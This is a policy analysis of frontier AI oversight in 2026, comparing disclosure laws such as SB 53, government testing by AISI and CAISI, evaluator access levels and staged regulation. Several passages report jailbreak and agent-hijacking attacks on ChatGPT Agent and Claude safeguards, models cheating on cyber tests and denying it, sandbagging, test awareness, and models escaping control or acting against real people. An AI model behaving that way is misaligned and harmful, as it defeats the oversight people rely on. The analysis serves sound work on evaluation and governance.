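Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors would reply that disclosure gives officials the evidence they need to write a good standard and exposes weak work in the meantime. Events of the past year support the second claim. SaferAI could grade the frameworks, and the Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with its promises, only because the companies had published those frameworks and promises.

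Exposure has had less effect on what the companies must do. A developer whose framework scores 8 percent can comply fully with SB 53, because the act penalises broken promises but not weak ones. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer vague wording. Suppose one company promises ten outside tests of each model and carries out nine, while another promises to "consider" outside tests and carries out none. The first could be fined up to $1 million for violating its framework, while the second has probably complied with its own, although it did less to find the dangers.

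The reply also assumes that government bodies can verify what the companies claim. But California's legislators dropped the audit requirement from SB 53, and New York's dropped a similar one after fierce opposition, according to CSIS.

The hack moved several participants towards stricter rules. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In November the Governor of California released recommendations that the state set baseline standards instead of the companies. Developers would have to undergo independent testing both while training a model and when releasing it. They would also have to report more about incidents, which even defenders of the original approach want.

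Agreement on reporting still leaves open what the baseline should contain, and SaferAI's results give some guidance. A company that adopted the best existing practices would score 75 percent for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, but only 39 percent for analysing risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy their governance from older industries, while some of the methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. A state could therefore require an internal audit or a named risk officer now, and make developers report every escape from a test environment. It could not yet write a sound rule for calculating the chance of a catastrophe, and if it required a figure anyway, nobody could check it.

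## Whether government tests find the dangers that matter

Developers can report only the dangers they have noticed. Government testing helps if it finds dangers that developers missed, or measures known ones in a way that outsiders have more reason to trust. The best published evidence that it can do this is AISI's report of 1 December 2026 that two of OpenAI's models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help.

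### A network with no planted way in

The network, Zero Energy, is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. AISI's earlier ranges had a weak path built in for models to find, but Zero Energy has none. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber-defence agency, helped review the design.

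Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate areas for corporate work, network management and research. The defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that protects individual machines. Each model started with no login, on a computer that could reach the network. It had to recover the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research area, which would give it control of the Windows systems there. AISI told the models the goal but not how to reach it.

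| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. After twelve successes in a row, the true success rate is probably above 78 percent, because a model with that rate would have only about a 5 percent chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

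Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it worked badly with the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. But Zorz notes that AISI thought better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

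A member of the public therefore couldn't use GPT-6.2 Astra to hack a real company for $168. But someone who stole the model's weights or got past its safeguards would have a tool that can autonomously hack a network that specialists had tried to secure. The Decoder reported that open models trail the leading closed ones by about seven months in AISI's tests. If that gap holds, anyone may be able to download a model with this ability by the middle of 2027, so defenders have until then to prepare.

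It is less clear whether AISI discovered this danger or confirmed it. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking under its own framework when it launched the model, about two weeks before AISI published its results. But AISI had tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, so OpenAI may have known the results by the launch. Either way, outsiders no longer have to take the company's word for the rating. The result also surprised AISI, whose chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

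Once a model passes a test every time, the test is of limited use for measuring later models. AISI can still use Zero Energy to compare their speed and cost, but not to find out how much harder a network they could break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers only OpenAI's models, though the institute expects to test other companies' models later. Until then, a regulator can't use Zero Energy to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's or Google's.

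### Flaws that developers fixed

The clearest cases in which a government test made a product safer date from 2025. That July, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and other software on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws but at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. After more analysis, its team combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

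If CAISI had stopped after its first look at ChatGPT Agent, it would have recorded two faults as harmless. It had early access to the product but carried out the attack on the released version, so customers were already using a product with this weakness.

AISI worked with OpenAI for longer. From May to August 2025, it attacked the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people make biological weapons. It looked especially for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards on almost any forbidden topic. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing the product, retraining some of its filters and improving how it enforced its rules, and AISI attacked again. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get through, and developing them set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before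 they succeeded.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives similar examples. Government testers got past an early version of the company's filters by falsely stating that a human had reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched that flaw. Another attack hid a harmful conversation in code, and Anthropic decided to redesign its safeguards instead of blocking only that method.

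These accounts come from the companies, which had an incentive to pick cases that ended well. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, took a broader view and reviewed 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. Stephen Casper and three co-authors identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these findings (86 percent), they could find no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

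Some of those companies may have fixed the problem quietly. The study counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific measure and said which finding had prompted it. The study also covers much more than government tests, so it doesn't show whether companies take officials more seriously than academics. But it suggests that a regulator can't assume a company will act on a finding. Of the 211 findings the researchers tried to trace into public policy, 40 had some documented influence and only one led to binding action.

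The fixes described by OpenAI and Anthropic all concern people who misuse a model or attack its users, although the danger behind the summer's worst incidents was a model escaping its developer's control. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) suggests that this imbalance will be hard to correct, because testing for misuse may be easier than testing for misaligned behaviour by the model itself.

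### How a test can miss an ability

A test can show that a model is able to do a dangerous task, but a model that fails may have done so only because the test was poor. For this reason, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a test result as a lower bound on a model's ability. Officials who want to know whether a model is safe need an upper bound, which is much harder to get.

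Weak elicitation is the most common reason for the difference. A tester who can't see a model's reasoning or turn off its safeguards may mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. Testers may also use outdated methods. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations prompted models the way a user asks a chatbot a question. A hacking agent may work for 15 hours with tools that such a test doesn't provide. Even AISI doesn't adapt every test to every model, and it has said that its results for open models may slightly understate their best performance.

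Cheating can cause the opposite mistake, because a model that finds the answer key gets a skilled hacker's score without necessarily having the skill. In July 2026 AISI reported that all five frontier models it had checked for cheating had cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Testers therefore have to read the record of what a model did. For GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, that record was 73 million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write).

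### How much access testers need

Testers can elicit more of a model's capabilities when the developer gives them more access to the model, more information about it and more time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access, each combining these three elements.

| | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | When it may suit |
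|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (AL1) | Testers ask questions and read answers and reasoning, including from versions without safety training or filters | Instructions built into the product, topics in the training data, outline of the company's own results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| Level 2 (AL2) | Testers can also retrain the model on their own data and see the probability it gives each possible word | Adds tool settings and a detailed account of how the company ran its tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
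| Level 3 (AL3) | Testers can also see and alter the model's internal calculations and inspect its filters directly | Adds the make-up of the training data, full internal test reports and the design of the software around the model | More than 20 business days | Exceptional jumps in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

The levels matter because a model's answers may not reveal everything it can do. A model that has learned to refuse questions about pathogens may still contain the knowledge, and testers can bring it out by briefly retraining the model on their own examples. At Level 3, testers can look for signs of a hidden ability or of dishonesty in the model's internal calculations, even if its answers reveal nothing.

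Charnock and colleagues defined the levels to clarify the EU's Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't describe it in detail. They think Level 1 is the minimum the Code allows and that frontier companies could already offer Level 2. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers some Level 2 access. Anthropic, for example, shared live scores from its filters. When the paper appeared in January 2026, no outside evaluator had yet tried Level 3 access on a closed model.

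Time was the weakest part of the testing arrangements reviewed. The European Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers with three weeks or less usually have to rely on methods they already have, and can't design new ones or repeat a test that went wrong. The 30 days in the US executive order include about 21 business days, which would just meet the Code's minimum, but 30 days is the maximum under the order, so a company may give less.

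Giving testers more access has drawbacks. Someone who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and design, and a leaked list of weaknesses in its safeguards would help attackers. Developers also have to assign staff to supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can keep most of these risks small with secure connections, confidentiality agreements and one staff member in charge of the test. A longer test also has to start on an earlier version of the model, a problem that security measures can't solve.

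### Models that behave differently outside the test

Better access doesn't help much if a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. Similarly, a restaurant inspector who announces a visit doesn't learn how clean the kitchen usually is. Apollo raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had deceived testers unusually rarely. The low rate could mean that the model was honest or that it could tell when it was being tested.

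A model could also hide an ability by failing tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To test for hacking ability, testers can give the model a clear goal and many attempts, and one success shows that it has the ability. They can't establish honesty this way, because a model that answers honestly in every test could still lie in a situation it treats as real. Examining the model's internal calculations might help, but that requires Level 3 access.

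Test results also go out of date. In AISI's tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. A later version succeeded in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, two equally able models would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. But the later version also broke into a simulated industrial control system, which no previous model had done, and this is stronger evidence that it had improved. An official who relied on the first test would have underestimated the later version, which had the same name.

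Tests before release also come too late to catch dangers inside the company, such as the unreleased models that attacked Hugging Face. An earlier test might have shown that those models could hack their way out of a network, but the escape also depended on how well OpenAI had secured its research environment and how closely its staff watched the warnings. Officials have to inspect the company, as ARI proposes, to check its security and monitoring.

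### Whether governments have enough skilled people

Both institutes' results are better evidence of their expertise than official descriptions of their staff. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls AISI's team one of the largest of its kind in the world, and NIST describes CAISI's scientists as a leading group in machine learning and cybersecurity. Among the results, the attack on ChatGPT Agent took knowledge of both conventional hacking and AI, and OpenAI's own security team had not found it. AISI also knew enough to build Zero Energy, though it needed help from SpecterOps and the National Cyber Security Centre.

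Staff time limits this work more than computing does. At the median cost, all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would cost about $2,000, but the network took five months to build and was breached the first time AISI used it. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack, and the institute has since built a series of harder ranges. If models keep improving at this pace, testers will have to start building the next range before they know how the current one performs.

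AI can do some of the testers' work. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and the government testers who examined Anthropic's filters built a system that improves its own attacks. CAISI and UK AISI can also divide the work, as they did in July when they jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

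A skilled team can still lose control of its own test, as AISI did in July when models took unauthorised actions against real people. According to OpenAI, AISI told the company about the problem nine days after the test began. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it resumed most of its evaluations only at the end of September, after adding new network controls and monitoring and reviewing the design of its tests. During those weeks the British government lacked new results from the tests most likely to reveal dangerous hacking abilities. The new controls may also make it harder to draw out a model's full abilities, since a real attacker's model would have no such limits.

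CAISI is probably more fragile than AISI, because its budget is much smaller and its leadership changed three times in 2026. Most of its evaluations are secret, so outsiders can't judge how well it tests for nuclear or biological weapons risks, where classified knowledge should help most.

### What a pass is worth

A test that misses some dangers can still be very useful. Suppose that out of 1,000 models, 200 have a certain dangerous ability and 800 don't. (These figures are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.) A government test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones, so it passes 40 dangerous models and 720 safe ones. The chance that a model is dangerous falls from 20 percent before the test to 40 ÷ (40 + 720), or about 5 percent, for a model that passes.

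If poor elicitation causes the test to catch only 40 percent of the dangerous models, 120 of them pass, along with the same 720 safe ones. A model that passes then has a 14 percent chance of being dangerous (120 ÷ 840).

Now suppose officials have only the developer's assurance that a model is safe. Some developers of dangerous models know about the problem and say so, but others haven't looked hard enough to find it. If developers give the assurance for 70 percent of 200 dangerous models and 95 percent of 800 safe ones, officials receive 140 false assurances and 760 true ones. An assurance then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20 to about 16 percent (140 ÷ 900), because developers give it for most dangerous models too.

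| Evidence in the model's favour | Dangerous models with it | Safe models with it | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20 percent |
| Developer's assurance | 140 | 760 | 16 percent |
| Pass on the weak test | 120 | 720 | 14 percent |
| Weak test and assurance | 84 | 684 | 11 percent |
| Pass on the strong test | 40 | 720 | 5 percent |
| Strong test and assurance | 28 | 684 | 4 percent |

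The last row assumes that the two kinds of evidence fail independently. Developers give assurances for 28 (70 percent) of the 40 dangerous models that pass the strong test, and for 684 (95 percent) of the 720 safe ones. In practice, the company and the government might both miss the same hidden ability, especially if they use similar tests. If developers gave assurances for all 40 dangerous models, the chance of danger would be 40 ÷ 724, or 5.5 percent, and the assurance would be worthless as a second check.

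The strong test flags 80 safe models as well as 160 dangerous ones, so a third of its warnings are false. Officials who delayed every flagged model would often delay a harmless one, and they would need a second, more thorough test before taking drastic action.

According to these figures, disclosure helps most when testers use it to improve the test. A regulator with the weak test can add the developer's assurance and reduce the chance of danger from 14 to 11 percent. If the developer instead tells the testers enough to raise the test's success rate from 40 to 80 percent, the chance falls to 5 percent. The increase from 40 to 80 percent is also invented, but there are good reasons to expect some improvement. Testers who know that a model was trained on a lot of virology can concentrate on virology. If they know the product's built-in instructions, they can tell whether the model couldn't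 answer a question or was instructed not to. The company's own test reports let outsiders look for things it forgot to check.

Anthropic found that government testers could aim at promising targets "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses" when it gave them the design of its safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and the exact rules its filters enforced. This material is far more detailed than anything SB 53 requires a company to publish, and most of it would be dangerous to publish. But testers who start from the company's list of risks may miss the same risks the company missed, so some of them should work without the list.

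Testers also need time to use the information. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers with only a few days are unlikely to get through a large technical file, so a developer could hand over everything the testers asked for and still face the weaker test.

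## Which approach keeps demands in proportion to risk

Oversight is in proportion to risk if it requires little of developers of harmless models and a lot of developers of dangerous ones. Legislators control this by choosing which developers a law covers, how much it requires of them, and what triggers further requirements. The American state laws rely mostly on coverage. They sort developers by size and give every company in a tier much the same duties, whatever its models can do.

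### Size as a stand-in for danger

Danger is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually measure the computing power used in training instead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, considers this a useful proxy because models trained with more computing power tend to score higher on benchmarks. The measure is also convenient because a company can work out before training whether a model will be covered.

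CSIS used Epoch's estimates to compare how many models the laws cover. In May 2026 it counted three models above 10²⁶ operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. By this count, the EU's heavier duties apply to about eighteen models, while the state laws apply to three, from two companies.

The true numbers are almost certainly higher. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by September 2025. Epoch has to rely on public information, and its charts omit models for which it has no estimate. CSIS's top group includes nothing from Anthropic, whose Mythos model alarmed officials more than any other. The laws apply to the computing power a company actually used, which the company knows but outsiders have to estimate. SB 53 doesn't require transparency reports to include that figure, so the public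 can't be sure which companies the law covers.

Fixed thresholds also go out of date, as critics of SB 1047 feared. In 2020 only two models had used more than 10²³ operations, but in 2023 alone developers released over 40, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, in about 20 months they will use ten times as much computation as they do today. A model that matches today's leaders will still be over the threshold then, although it may no longer be unusual or especially dangerous.

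Dangerous abilities get cheaper to build over time. Dean Ball makes this point in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, and expects it to apply to Mythos too. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year. An ability that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ in a year, and after that a developer could reach it without being covered by any of the state laws. The EU's threshold would still cover it for about two more years.

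Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. At least every two years, they would have to consider whether an increase was warranted, taking gains in efficiency into account. Growth in the size of training runs is a reason to raise a threshold, but efficiency gains are mostly a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach the same abilities with smaller runs. Lowering a threshold would require a new act of Congress.

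The EU's power to designate smaller models avoids this problem. CSIS notes that an early draft of SB 53 included a slower version of this power. If the Attorney General found that smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Legislature would have received a report and decided whether to cover them. Legislators dropped the clause, although it partly addressed Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047 that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

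Revenue is a worse measure of danger than computing power. It shows what a company can afford, so it is useful for setting fees or audit requirements, but low revenue does not justify leaving a dangerous model unexamined. Spending is a better measure than revenue because it pays for the computing and the researchers, and a spending threshold can cover start-ups that have no sales. But the reported cost of a single model can leave out earlier spending that contributed to it. DeepSeek reportedly spent only $6 million on R1, after far more expensive experiments. A Michigan bill tries to address this by covering models that cost as little as $5 million in computing if the developer spent over $100 million on models in the previous year.

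Four invented developers show who gets missed:

| Developer and model | State laws | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion in yearly revenue, $30 billion spent on AI in three years; 3 × 10²⁶ operations; weak at hacking and biology | All duties | All duties, including a licensed auditor | All duties |
| Start-up with no revenue; 3 × 10²⁶ operations; excellent at hacking | Transparency and incident reports | Transparency and incident reports | All duties |
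| $1 billion in yearly revenue; efficient model, 5 × 10²⁵ operations; excellent at hacking | None | None | All duties |
| University laboratory; specialised biology model, 10²⁴ operations; helps design pathogens | None | None | None |

Both American approaches place the most duties on the company with the safest model. The EU does better with the two hacking models but treats the harmless one the same way. None of these laws covers the biology model, because they apply only to general-purpose models, so lowering the threshold would not bring it under them.

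### How much each method demands

Disclosure burdens a large developer so little that it is rarely out of proportion to the risk, even for a harmless model. But a company whose model can break into a well-defended network has to cover the same ten topics as one whose model can barely write a working script. Requiring longer documents would not make anyone examine the dangerous model more closely.

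Some disclosure regimes adjust their demands to risk. CSIS notes that under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough. A developer can also skip it if no qualified evaluators can be found. That exemption doesn't depend on risk, so it could apply even to the riskiest model on the market.

Governments can match the amount of testing to what a model can do. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest network in every run, which gave officials good reason to spend months testing it and its successors. They have much less reason to spend that long on a model that can't break into an easy network. But someone has to choose which models to test, decide what counts as too dangerous and say what the developer must do about it. If officials make those decisions without published rules, a company can't tell whether they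 are responding to the risk or to something else.

### Approval without stated criteria

Ball thinks this happened in the United States in June 2026. In his essay he accepts that the risks are serious and that the government has to act. He objects that the executive order of 2 June set up testing that was voluntary on paper but amounted to licensing in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. He predicted that, without a standard to apply, officials would say no whenever a company asked to release a model as capable as Mythos.

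Ball's main evidence was the order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 9 June the company had released two versions of the same model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small group of organisations got Mythos 5, which had fewer, for defensive security work. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards beforehand with the US government, AISI and private testers. A person close to the company said the government had approved the release, Freifeld and Shepardson reported for Reuters in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

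On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger.

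Officials have since given several explanations. The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". The article also reported the administration's view that Amazon's method had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking ability. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the executive order. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes without giving details, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

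In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, answered questions in Congress about press reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, according to S&P Global (2026). "It was based on our evaluation of the risks." He said that CAISI makes such assessments and that the letter had not needed review by other departments.

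By then the Commerce Department had ended the restrictions. It let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick announced that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). The executive order issued four weeks earlier had stated that it did not authorise any such approval requirement.

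Whether the order was proportionate depends on what the bypass made possible. If it gave anyone with an account the full abilities of Mythos 5, delay was dangerous, and officials were right to act before they had written a rule. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model the company tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, though others with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. If the result is correct, the government shut down a product for all its users while the same ability remained available elsewhere.

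The legal basis was also new. Commerce normally uses such letters to restrict sales to particular buyers who may be involved in weapons work, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that three department opinions between 2009 and 2014 had said that using software remotely was not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still pending in Congress. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) had argued in May that the administration had no authority to make companies submit models for vetting, but that offered little protection to a company whose model officials wanted withdrawn.

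On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick with the questions that a proportionate system would have answered in advance. They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had judged all models by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). One of the four, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later.

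Ball's prediction was too gloomy, because the government approved Fable 5 soon after his essay. It had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected customers at first, but that delay ended too. His complaint about criteria has held up better. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that a formal approval agency would at least have to give reasons and hear appeals. Kessler also told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's voluntary path. Kessler had just used those tools, so companies have good reason to treat the path as compulsory.

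Ball was about to join OpenAI when he wrote the essay, and he is affiliated with Fathom, a group that promotes the licensed private auditors he recommends. But the case against official discretion doesn't depend on his solution. An essay in Lawfare, written while the executive order was on hold, made a case for tolerating some discretion. It accepted that even a voluntary programme would help officials pick winners and losers, but argued that the threat of AI-enabled hacking was serious enough to justify one.

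### Where drug-style approval fits badly

One remedy for secret criteria is a formal approval system like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a company must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next step. The tests and the regulator's veto strengthen each other. A drug company tests more carefully because it needs permission to sell, and it stays on good terms with the regulator because it will need permission for its next drug.

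Carpenter and Ezell found that requiring approval before sale works for drugs under conditions that frontier AI largely fails to meet. It is hard to say when a changing model has become a new product. They also point out that drug regulators know which harms to look for. Liver damage, for example, is common enough in trials for statisticians to estimate how often a drug causes it, but no one has such a rate for AI catastrophes. A failed drug is also safe in storage, whereas someone can steal an unreleased model, so approval at the point of sale comes too late to prevent some of the harm.

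Other conditions are more favourable to oversight. Only a few companies build frontier models, and training one takes so much computing power that data centre owners could notice a run the developer had not declared. Both advantages will shrink if training gets cheaper.

Approval also takes a lot of staff and persistence. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, who see hundreds of figures from each bank every quarter. Even the FDA struggles to follow up after a drug goes on sale. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had met only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

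Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could someday work for AI. American drug law began in 1906 with the power to remove products already on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies didn't have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Under the earlier, lighter rules, regulators learned what to measure. Disclosure and voluntary tests could serve the same purpose for AI. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge the risk that a catastrophe could happen before anyone has learned enough to prevent it.

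### Letting evidence trigger more scrutiny

A staged law would combine disclosure and testing by demanding little at first and more when there is evidence of danger. Every covered developer would file a short report listing the computing power it used, how it uses its models internally, and each model's scores on a fixed set of screening tests. A score above a published level would lead to a full test by government staff or a licensed auditor. If the model failed that test, or if a serious incident occurred, inspectors would examine the company itself.

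Take two imaginary models, each trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations by companies of the same size. SB 53 requires the same documents from both developers. A staged law would treat them very differently:

| Stage | Customer-service model | Model that is good at hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Short filing | Scores below every trigger level | Breaks into the screening network in three of ten attempts |
| Full test | None, unless officials pick it for a random check | Testers get 20 business days, and find a way past its safeguards |
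| Inspection | None | Inspectors check how the company guards the weights, monitors the model and uses it internally |
| Outcome | Company can release it after filing | Company can release it after fixing the safeguards and passing a second test |

The government could publish the trigger levels but keep the test questions secret, so that developers would know the rules but couldn't train their models for the answers. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* credits the June executive order with a first step in this direction, because the order uses a classified benchmark to select models by what they can do. But the order keeps both the trigger level and the questions secret.

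Problems discovered after a release need their own trigger for action. Anthropic has started work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for rating jailbreaks. It would measure how much a technique adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic was right about Amazon's bypass, the bypass would score low on the first measure, which would justify repairing the safeguards but not withdrawing the model. If officials were right, it would score much higher. With this scale, the two sides would still have disagreed in June, but about something they could measure. A regulator shouldn't let the companies decide which score requires action, because their own products are at stake.

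Officials could state their criteria through existing export control procedures. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control in a holding category for items not yet on its main list. Every developer would then know which features concern the government.

The choice of trigger matters a great deal. The earlier example had 1,000 invented models, 200 of them dangerous, and a full test that catches 80 percent of the dangerous models it examines. Developers vouched for 70 percent of the dangerous models and 95 percent of the safe ones. Suppose now that a quick screening test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 30 percent of the safe ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the full test.

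| Models that get the full test | Number of full tests | Dangerous models caught |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 160 |
| Those flagged by the screening test | 420 | 144 |
| Those their developers don't vouch for | 100 | 48 |

With the screening test, officials catch 90 percent as many dangerous models as they would by testing every model, using 42 percent of the tests. If they rely on developers' assurances, they catch less than a third as many. Developers' filings should therefore include results on tests the government has chosen, rather than the developers' own opinions of whether their models are dangerous. At roughly $440,000 per CAISI evaluation, testing all eighteen or so models in CSIS's count would cost about $8 million, most of CAISI's yearly budget. Testing 42 percent of them would cost a little over $3 million.

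Even with a fixed screening test, a company could make less effort on the test to keep its model's score below the trigger level, or the model could fail on purpose. Random checks would discourage companies from holding back, but might not reveal deliberate failure by the model. A more basic problem is that good screening tests may not exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this objection to a plan from OpenAI, saying that the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors "on which everything else depends" are much less developed than the plan's other parts. The objection is weakest for hacking, where AISI has a series of practice networks of increasing difficulty. It is much stronger for loss of control, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere. A staged law could start with hacking, but for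 loss of control it would have to rely more on inspecting companies.

Timing is also a problem, because catching models like the ones that attacked Hugging Face would require developers to run the screening tests before giving a model broad access to their own systems, and again as it improved. Ball expects that models may eventually change every day or even differ for each user, leaving no fixed version to test. The law could then apply the stages to companies instead of models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer. Once any of a company's models reached a trigger level, the company would face closer inspection for a set period, such as a year.

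Ball also argues that developers learn how to improve safeguards only from large-scale public use, so holding a model back for a long time also harms safety. This is a reason to set deadlines for the later stages and to let a company release a model to a limited group while it fixes a problem.

Inspectors would still have to judge whether a repair was good enough. Written reasons and a right of appeal would make that judgment easier to challenge, but they would protect developers only if officials had to use the staged procedure. In June the government used export law instead of its ten-day-old voluntary process. A staged law would therefore need a clause ruling out other routes, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, and Congress would have to be confident that the procedure would work quickly enough in an emergency.
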